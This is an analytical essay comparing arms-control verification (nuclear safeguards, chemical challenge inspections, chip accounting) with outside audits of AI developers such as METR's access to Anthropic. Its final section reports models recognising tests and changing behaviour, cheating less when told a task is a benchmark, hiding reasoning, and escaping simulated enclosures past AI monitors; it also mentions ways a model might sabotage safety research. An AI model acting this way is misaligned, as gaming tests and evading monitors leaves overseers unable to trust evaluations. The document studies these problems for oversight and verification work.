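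METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which METR had access to the participating companies' most capable internal models. In the autumn assessment, METR had to rely on figures that Anthropic supplied, so the work was closer to auditing a chemical plant's records than to measuring a warhead.

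Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Several different figures lie behind that judgement, and they are easy to confuse:

| What it measures | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of how much faster models are improving | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
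| The same, from benchmark scores alone | About 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores under other assumptions about task difficulty | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| How much faster staff felt at their own work | About 12 times | Informal poll |

The benchmark estimate uses a combined score from many tests. If that score had been rising by 10 points a year, it would now be rising by about 19. The 1.5 to 2.8 interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models to include. The wider range is therefore a better guide to what can be concluded from the benchmarks, and at its lower end there is hardly any acceleration.

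Staff estimated their own speed-up by reacting to messages with emojis, so METR gave the poll little weight. The poll also did not measure how much faster research progressed. A researcher who can write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for chips to run it, and the experiment may find nothing useful.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI by October, though it called this a subjective estimate. By that estimate, if the rate of improvement had doubled, other causes such as hiring alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

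Readers cannot check much of this. METR could share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. The table was difficult to write because clear descriptions of some of the redactions would have revealed what they hid. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

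Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling up models, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster. The risk of helping others move faster is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because a report on dangerous acceleration could help others to accelerate, much as a published warhead design could help others to build a bomb. But the argument also suits Anthropic, since the redactions protect its lead over competitors, and readers cannot tell which passages would have been dangerous to publish.

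The assessment only partly tested the October terms. It began two months before Anthropic announced them, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just information in agreed categories. Limiting redactions to those categories might have left more evidence in the report, but it might have made no difference if Anthropic counted details of how it trains models as confidential intellectual property.

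The internal measurements that show how quickly a company is advancing can also show a competitor what works. For this question, secrets and evidence of risk therefore overlapped, although the exclusion of architecture assumed they were mostly separate.

### The public and private versions of a report

METR could also compare Anthropic's regular public reports on the risks from its models with the fuller private versions. In the August 2026 public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put the speed-up just below two in the private version and considered this more likely too high than too low, but still thought a speed-up of more than two was plausible.

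METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two". The public statement was literally true, and Anthropic had some reason to think the real figure was lower, but the wording left readers more confident than the company was. An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this.

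The difference could affect decisions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A separate METR review in October covered the danger that a model might work against its developers. 春夏冬 reports that METR again agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. The private report described real cases of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public report implied, and that two ways a model might sabotage safety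 research were more dangerous than it implied. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed.

Anthropic had the right to redact or block the October review and did neither. METR made small changes to the review's wording and improved the method of one experiment, but kept the conclusions.

In both cases, access helped METR find a problem that the public report obscured. In May, METR (2026) had found a more basic error in the February report, whose summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a no. METR judged that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but accepted the conclusion, partly because METR's own tests supported it.

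### Believing a verdict without seeing the evidence

When the evidence is secret, readers have to ask how likely the evaluator would be to reach the same verdict even if that verdict were wrong. A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model's risk is low. An independent evaluator would report "low" 90% of the time if the risk were low and 20% of the time if it were not. But the reader also thinks there is a 30% chance that the evaluator is so close to the company that it would report "low" whatever it found.

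| Verdict | Chance that risk is low, if the evaluator is certainly independent | Chance that risk is low, if the reader has doubts |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 82% | 68% |
| "Not low" | 11% | 11% |

Doubts about an evaluator's independence make a reassuring verdict much less convincing. They don't weaken an alarming verdict, because an evaluator that always protects the company would never have published it.

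METR's criticisms therefore deserve more weight than its reassurances, at least from a reader who suspects it of being too friendly. Its doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are a good example. The finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast is a weaker example, because the company may not have minded that finding. Amodei had been warning about acceleration himself, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Some investors would see rapid progress as good news.

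The calculation also assumes that the evaluator is either honest or completely captured. A real evaluator might publish mild criticism to look independent while withholding anything worse. A second evaluator who saw the same evidence could check for this without making the evidence public. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators to have METR's level of access and each publish its own analysis. If they disagreed, readers would learn that the hidden evidence was open to interpretation, which METR says was true of much of what it saw.

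### How the terms compare with managed access

At a nuclear site, the limits on inspectors come from an agreement between a state and an international agency. In AI, they come from a contract with the company, so most of the decisions that the Additional Protocol shares or gives to others remain with the host:

| | Additional Protocol | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
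| Who defines the secret? | The treaty lists the permitted grounds | Categories set in advance, which Anthropic interprets | OpenAI can ask for redaction of any non-public information |
| Who settles a dispute? | The agency's board can take it up | Anthropic decides on redactions | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |
| What if the host hides too much? | The agency reports that it could not meet its objective | METR can say how much access it had | Transluce can report what OpenAI refused |
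| Who chooses the inspectors? | The agency, but the state can reject individuals | A small METR team under contract | Transluce, but OpenAI must approve each person |
| Who can end the access? | The state, but it may break a treaty by doing so | Anthropic, which admitted METR voluntarily | It ends after six weeks |

The biggest difference is in the third row. Article 7 limits how much the host can hide, because inspectors must still be able to provide credible assurance. AI evaluators can instead tell the public that the company hid too much, which is better than silence but does not get them the missing evidence.

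Outside evaluators working inside AI companies have one advantage over IAEA inspectors. The inspectors visit briefly and see mostly what they asked to see, whereas METR's staff work alongside employees and can hear about problems they did not know to look for. A company that wanted to deceive them would have to keep up the pretence every day. This advantage depends on how freely the staff can move around, so it is much smaller for a six-week project with a fixed scope.

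### Can evaluators be independent of their hosts?

Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not meaningfully check Anthropic because it was too close to the company and had too few staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

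METR is fairly independent financially. It relies on donations and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It does accept free use of companies' models for evaluations, research and engineering. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR may meet the financial part, but it clearly depends on Anthropic for the access it needs to do this kind of work. That dependence gives an evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting the company, even if the company pays it nothing.

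Social ties are harder to deal with. The people who know most about advanced AI tend to have worked together, and a rule excluding all of them could leave only evaluators who do not know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Disclosure lets readers allow for the ties but does not remove them. The problem is smaller in arms control, because an inspector from a rival state has little reason to favor the host.

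Whether the complaint about staffing is fair depends on the job. Six people is more than the two to four who usually inspect a chemical plant, but those inspectors answer a narrow question about listed chemicals. METR's six have to judge a company that constantly changes its models and produces far more internal data than they could read. They can investigate a few questions thoroughly but will have to ignore many others.

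The October terms, which Anthropic announced after Gyges wrote, partly address Gyges's criticism about authority. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but kept the power to remove METR. Gyges is right that this makes METR very different from a bank examiner, which is Anthropic's own comparison. An examiner has the government's authority, and a bank cannot remove one over an awkward report. Anthropic could remove METR for that reason, with some damage to its reputation.

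Anthropic partly agrees. It describes its arrangement as voluntary and thinks every leading AI company should do the same. According to 春夏冬, it also wants a shared fund or governments to pay evaluators eventually. Neither funding source exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, which creates the financial dependence that METR avoids.

None of these safeguards would be enough against a company determined to cheat. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR said that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even honest arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely influence the company's decisions.

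### Assurance levels and the White House accord

An "outside audit" can mean anything from a short review to permanent supervision, so Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They range from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a general baseline for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the few leading developers.

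METR's autumn assessment belongs towards the lower end of this scale. It lasted 11 weeks, and Anthropic supplied the records and could refuse requests. A treaty between rivals would need a review near the top, because each side would have to assume that the other might cheat. One use of the scale is to stop companies from describing a friendly review in terms that suggest a hostile one.

Outside audit is also becoming an official expectation in the United States. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that, according to Anthropic, includes working with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of meeting this commitment.

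In early December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. It also reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are to apply are ready.

A promise to hire an auditor also leaves open how much the auditor will see, who can edit the report and what happens if the company refuses a request. A company could presumably keep that promise with anything from a level 1 review, which it can block, to the access METR has at Anthropic. SSI is not among the six companies.

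## Inspections on request and the search for undeclared activity

Measurement and managed access both start from something the host has declared, such as a container, a plant or an AI model. Neither would reveal a second plant that the host has not declared. To find one, inspectors need a reason to look elsewhere and the right to go there.

### How Iraq hid a weapons programme

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the reactors and fuel that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. In other buildings on the site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The full size of the programme became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections.

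The inspectors had followed their rules, which were written for declared facilities. Baker notes that every weapons programme the old system missed came to light, or ended, before it produced a weapon. This was partly luck. In principle the agency could already demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but doing so amounted to an accusation. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

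The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, dealt with cases like Tuwaitha by opening every building on a nuclear site to inspectors. It also meant that a visit to a suspect place no longer implied that the state had cheated, so the agency investigates such places far more often in states that accept the protocol than in others.

### A challenge inspection hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member have inspectors sent to any place in another member's territory, declared or not. Article IX grants this right (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*), and an annex sets the timetable (same site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*).

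The requesting state names the country, the type of site and the rule it thinks the host has broken, and supplies the information behind its suspicion. It can hold back the exact location until 12 hours before the inspectors land, when the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has to pass it on.

The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. To stop it, three-quarters of the members, or 31, must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the host may vote.

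For an undeclared site, the deadlines are:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary that the requesting state drew, or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The host has brought the team to the site |
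| 108 hours | The host lets the team inside |
| 84 hours of inspection | The team leaves, unless the host agrees to an extension |

Negotiating the boundary takes up most of the time. The requesting state draws a line at least 10 metres outside any building. A host that objects must propose a line that encloses the whole requested area, so it can keep inspectors further away but cannot exclude a building. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's line is used. Objecting only delays access, because the host must still let the inspectors inside the original line.

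During the argument, inspectors watch the exits. They can photograph traffic, check departing vehicles under managed access, and take samples of air, soil and waste water from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may not search people or private cars as they leave. A host would therefore struggle to remove a production line, but its staff could leave with papers or a hard drive.

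Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, much as they do at a declared chemical plant. The host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that any object it covers is unrelated to the suspected violation. It may protect national security, but not to hide a violation. No inspector may come from the host or the requesting state. The requesting state can send an observer if the host agrees, and the final report must mention any refusal.

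The team submits preliminary findings within 72 hours of returning to its office. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of it. The report must describe what the inspectors found and how much access the host gave them. The council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If the requesting state did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

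A host can keep inspectors out for five days after it learns which site they want to see. That is probably too little time to remove every trace of a chemical weapons plant, but ample time to delete computer files.

### Why nobody has requested one

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. Twenty-three years after the treaty came into force, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) described such a request as uncharted territory.

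One explanation is that members have easier ways to settle their doubts. A state can ask another to explain itself, and the answer is due within ten days. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports that the OPCW has dealt successfully with various states that fell short of their obligations by using informal clarification, technical assistance and decisions that set specific targets. These methods suit a government that is late or disorganised, but are less likely to work on one that is hiding weapons.

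The rules also make a request risky. A state that reveals the information behind its suspicion may expose a spy. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host used its five days to hide the evidence, the host gains a clean report and the requesting state may be accused of abusing the right to request inspections. The host could also retaliate with a request of its own.

In October 2025 the OPCW's head reminded its council that only member states can act on allegations of chemical weapons use and that the staff may not start an investigation themselves (OPCW, 2025). The staff must still be ready for one, and a July report lists repeated requests from members to maintain the capacity for challenge inspections (OPCW, 2025).

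Some officials and analysts have warned that if nobody uses the right to request an inspection, it will lose credibility and stop deterring anyone. It may still deter a little, since a state considering cheating cannot be sure that nobody will request one. The record does not show which effect is stronger.

Syria was the hardest case. It joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme, which was thought to be gone by 2016, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In April 2018, as Greengarden recounts, a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. Several governments accused Syria of keeping chemical weapons, but none requested a challenge inspection. They relied mainly on OPCW missions to investigate the attacks. A challenge inspection might not have achieved much, because a government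 fighting a civil war could have moved its weapons or said it could not keep the inspectors safe.

Inspectors gained better access only after that government fell in December 2024. OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September the inspectors were back and had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, so banned weapons had apparently survived a decade of international attention (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share, and warned that it might have to pause the work in Syria (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026).

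### Votes and quotas

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite voting rule. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council vote for it. This matters because many governments prefer to stay out of other countries' disputes and may abstain. If 22 members of the test-ban council abstained, the inspection would fail even if all the others supported it, whereas abstentions on the chemical weapons council help the requesting state. Nobody has tried the test-ban procedure because the treaty has never come into force, and Baker notes that it is not on track to do so.

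An earlier attempt to ban all nuclear tests failed partly over the number of inspections. In 1963 instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government regarded such visits as a cover for spying and offered at most three a year. The Americans reduced their demand to seven and would go no lower. The treaty the two countries signed with Britain that August left underground tests legal.

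If there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test, seven visits chosen at random would have a 7% chance of finding it, and three would have a 3% chance. Inspectors would have improved those odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but either quota would have been little use without instruments that could narrow the list. A quota for visits to data centres would have the same weakness if nobody could tell which buildings to inspect.

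### Chips as the item to count

Most proposals for AI verification would count chips, much as nuclear inspectors count kilograms of plutonium and uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and the number of calculations is a rough measure of what a model can do. Training data, methods and weights are much harder to track. The supply chain is also narrow. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, one makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors.

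The most detailed plan for chip accounting is in a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility.

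Each government would have 120 days to register these chips by location, type and, where possible, serial number. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so nobody could hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

The limit of 16 follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and achieve half their maximum speed. Sixteen H100s then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and the time they need to reach the banned level is:

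$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.6\times10^{16}}\approx 6.3\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}\approx 2\ \text{years}$$

They could reach the lower limit of 10²² in about a week, so the rule would not stop someone from training a small model in secret. A larger hidden group would be much faster. The table combines this calculation with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what such a facility looks like from outside:

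| Hidden H100s | Power | Outward signs | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hotel or hospital | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers that are unusual for so small a building | 28 hours |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of such a treaty most likely to fail. In the study they rely on, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a government might be able to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

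Sales records help only partly in locating AI chips. Of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings that house only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, however, inspectors would have to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start.

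The limits would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of calculations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a limit of 10²⁴ calculations would have to drop to about 10²³ to have the same effect, and 16 chips could reach that in under three months. They therefore also want to ban research into better training methods, but that research would be far harder to inspect than a building full of chips. Ansari adds that developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents. If that method keeps improving, inspectors may have no single large site to find.

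### Baker's case for optimism

Baker argued in 2023 that, after certain preparations, each of the main difficulties of checking compliance with rules on large AI training runs would be no greater than one faced by a nuclear verification system that states adopted and that worked.

Baker addresses three difficulties. The first is secrecy. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so disclosing the locations of data centres should be acceptable, but protecting what is on the chips would require new inspection methods. The second is cost. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The third is the lack of laws and precedents. Baker points out that every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker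 one. For example, the two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

This leads to two recommendations. The first is to develop private, secure and affordable ways to inspect chips. The second is to set up a limited inspection system soon, with powers that governments can extend quickly.

The historical comparison is persuasive, but much depends on preparation, and the chip technology is still not ready. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Counters built into chips to record how many calculations they perform would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become widespread. The history is also a warning, because governments greatly strengthened nuclear inspections only after Iraq had come close to a bomb.

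### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out what a full system might contain. They split the job into four parts. Two concern what the host has declared: that its models came from the training it described, and that they have the required properties. The other two concern what it has not: that known data centres did no other work, and that there are no hidden ones. Six largely independent methods, or layers, would cover these tasks:

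| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected log of what they run | Inspectors may not trust the maker |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors repeat some of the declared work and check that it accounts for the total use | Needs trusted computers and further research |
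| Whistleblowers | Staff report what they know | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The first three layers could give the most precise evidence, but a host could probably get around them today. The last three need little new technology. If each layer independently caught a violation half the time, all six together would miss one violation in 64, and the last three alone would miss one in eight. Real layers would be less independent than this. For example, a government that frightened its researchers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

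The plan also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it might not catch the 28-hour run in the earlier table.

### Challenge inspections in the draft AI treaty

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals for international AI agreements and found challenge inspections in six. The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter in some ways than the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people as well as vehicles leaving it. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

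Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but every inspection would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. This requirement is the procedure's weak point, because the two countries whose compliance matters most could each veto inspections of their own territory.

The draft partly makes up for this. The United States and China would keep monitoring each other with their own intelligence services, and a country that raised a concern would be owed an explanation within five days. If there were credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force. In that setting a veto would look suspicious, even though an innocent government might use one to protect a military site. Its rival would have to guess the reason,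 with much more at stake than in a dispute over an inspection.

New START instead gave each side a fixed number of inspections a year, without requiring a vote, although only at declared sites. An AI treaty could similarly give each country a few inspections a year without a vote, but at undeclared sites. The 1963 dispute suggests that countries would find it hard to agree on the number.

### A request against a developer that releases nothing

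No treaty gives any country the right to demand an inspection of an AI developer. But suppose two rival countries have accepted the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues and the voting rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention. In one country, a company that has never released a model has declared a data centre with 2,000 H100s.

The rival's satellites pick up more heat than expected from the building, which suggests it uses about 6 megawatts. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, the declared chips would use only 2 megawatts. A former employee also reports that a closed hall ran day and night for three weeks in March. If the other 4 megawatts powered 4,000 undeclared H100s, they could have performed about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations in that time, seven times the limit.

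This is a reasonable basis for a request. The company's secrecy alone would not be, because a developer may have commercial reasons to release nothing. The request should also be limited to what is in the closed hall and what it was doing in March, and leave aside whether the company's research is dangerous.

The chemical-weapons timetable would be much too slow for securing an AI company's records. Staff could delete the evidence within minutes, and a model with 400 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up only 200 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The company should therefore have to preserve its records from the moment it receives notice, and give the inspectors digital fingerprints of them within hours. The most urgent records are the logs of which programs ran on which chips, the saved copies of models, and the records of traffic between machines.

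National law would have to support inspections on request. In the United States, under BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the owner of a site facing a chemical challenge inspection has four hours to consent before the government seeks a criminal warrant. A similar rule for AI would also have to require the owner to preserve records during those hours.

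To check whether the records were true in the first place, the inspectors also need evidence the company does not control, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings and the chip seller's delivery notes.

The company could hide its weights, code, training data and research notes, and turn its screens to the wall. Unlike a chemical plant, which is allowed to log off its computers, it would have to leave them logged on, because logging off might erase evidence held in their memory. The inspectors would need to see the number and type of chips, their serial numbers, the cables between them, the power meters, and the time when each program started and stopped.

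Inspectors could then choose log entries at random and have a sealed computer repeat part of the work. The computer would attest only to whether the results match. If staff had falsified one entry in ten, 20 random checks would have an 88% chance of including at least one false entry.

The best outcome for the company would be for the hall to contain other hardware, such as ordinary processors for weather forecasting. The inspectors could confirm that quickly by opening a random selection of the machines. If they found 4,000 undeclared H100s, the company would have broken the rules, whatever the chips had been doing. A great advantage of counting chips is that inspectors could establish a violation without understanding the company's research.

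Inspectors who found unexplained power use in a data hall would want to know how serious it was. Suppose the company says that the chips were only running an existing model, and the checked logs account for 95% of the unexplained power. The remaining 5% could have supplied 200 chips for three weeks, enough for about 3.6 × 10²³ calculations. The inspectors could then report that the hall had not broken the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ calculations in those weeks, but they could not rule out a smaller run that needed approval. Their report should state how much computation is unaccounted for, because "no evidence of illegal training" would sound more reassuring than the evidence allows.

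If the company refused to let the sealed computer repeat any of the work, the inspectors should report that the question was unresolved, as chemical inspectors must when a host limits their access. Even a complete answer would cover only one building for three weeks. To look for other buildings, the inspectors could give the seller the chips' serial numbers and ask how many more chips the company had bought and where those chips went.

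## Differences between warheads and AI models that weaken the analogy

Inspectors can count AI chips much as they count missiles. The nuclear precedents fit less well when inspectors have to examine the model itself or how a company trained it. A difference between warheads and models may make a verification technique unworkable, less effective or only more expensive. The same difference can also affect sealed tests and managed access differently.

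### Nobody can measure safety

Two laboratories that weigh the same piece of plutonium will get nearly the same result. Physical measurements have also settled some subtle questions in arms control. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

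AI researchers have no comparable way to detect in advance that a model will do harm. Some are trying to translate models' internal workings into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the results would yet convince experts across the field.

The lack of an agreed definition of "safe" is less of a problem for attribute measurement than it may seem, because the machines that measured plutonium checked for agreed properties and did not determine whether an object was a warhead. A developer and an evaluator could likewise agree on a maximum score in a test of hacking skill without defining "safe".

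A low score on an AI test is weaker evidence than a high reading on a plutonium measurement. The machines that measured plutonium had to show that an object contained at least a certain amount, and a reading above the threshold does that. An AI test usually has to show that a model can do no more than a certain amount, but the model may have abilities that the evaluator didn't see. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who makes 50 attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 500 has a 99% chance of at least one.

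Template measurement is even harder to apply to AI models, because it needs a trusted reference. A warhead taken from a missile in service can be that reference, but a model's being in service shows only that the company finds it useful, and nobody has a model that both sides know to be safe.

Even if inspectors had a model known to be safe for comparison, a close match to it would prove little. An object that resembles a warhead in every measurement is probably built much like one, but a model can be almost identical to a safe one and still be dangerous. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted that fine-tuning a model on dangerous data can easily and cheaply remove its safeguards, and this may change the weights only slightly.

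Template measurement can't test whether an AI model is safe because there is no safe reference model to compare it with, although fingerprints can still show that two models are the same. Attribute measurement is weaker for AI models than for plutonium but still usable, especially when a rule concerns one specific ability.

### Models that react to a test

An AI model may behave differently when its task looks like a test, whereas plutonium gives off neutrons whether or not a detector is present. Designers of warhead protocols assume that any deception comes from the host, but an AI evaluation could produce a misleading result even if both the developer and the evaluator are honest.

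Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. In June, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from recognising almost no tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

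Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the older Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

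Anthropic has looked for the same effect in its own audits. It found signs in 43% of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of being tested had shaped something the model chose to do, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little or nothing about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

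AI models can behave worse in tests than in real use, although people fear the reverse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

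A test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, so an inspector cannot correct for the error just by making the pass mark stricter.

Evaluators can look for signs in a model's written reasoning that it suspects a test, but such signs are becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor, typically another AI model, that saw only their actions.

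UK AISI warned in May, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that oversight might get worse. The full December report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), found that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening faster than the team had expected. This is a problem for embedded evaluators too, because reading transcripts is one of their main advantages over a sealed test.

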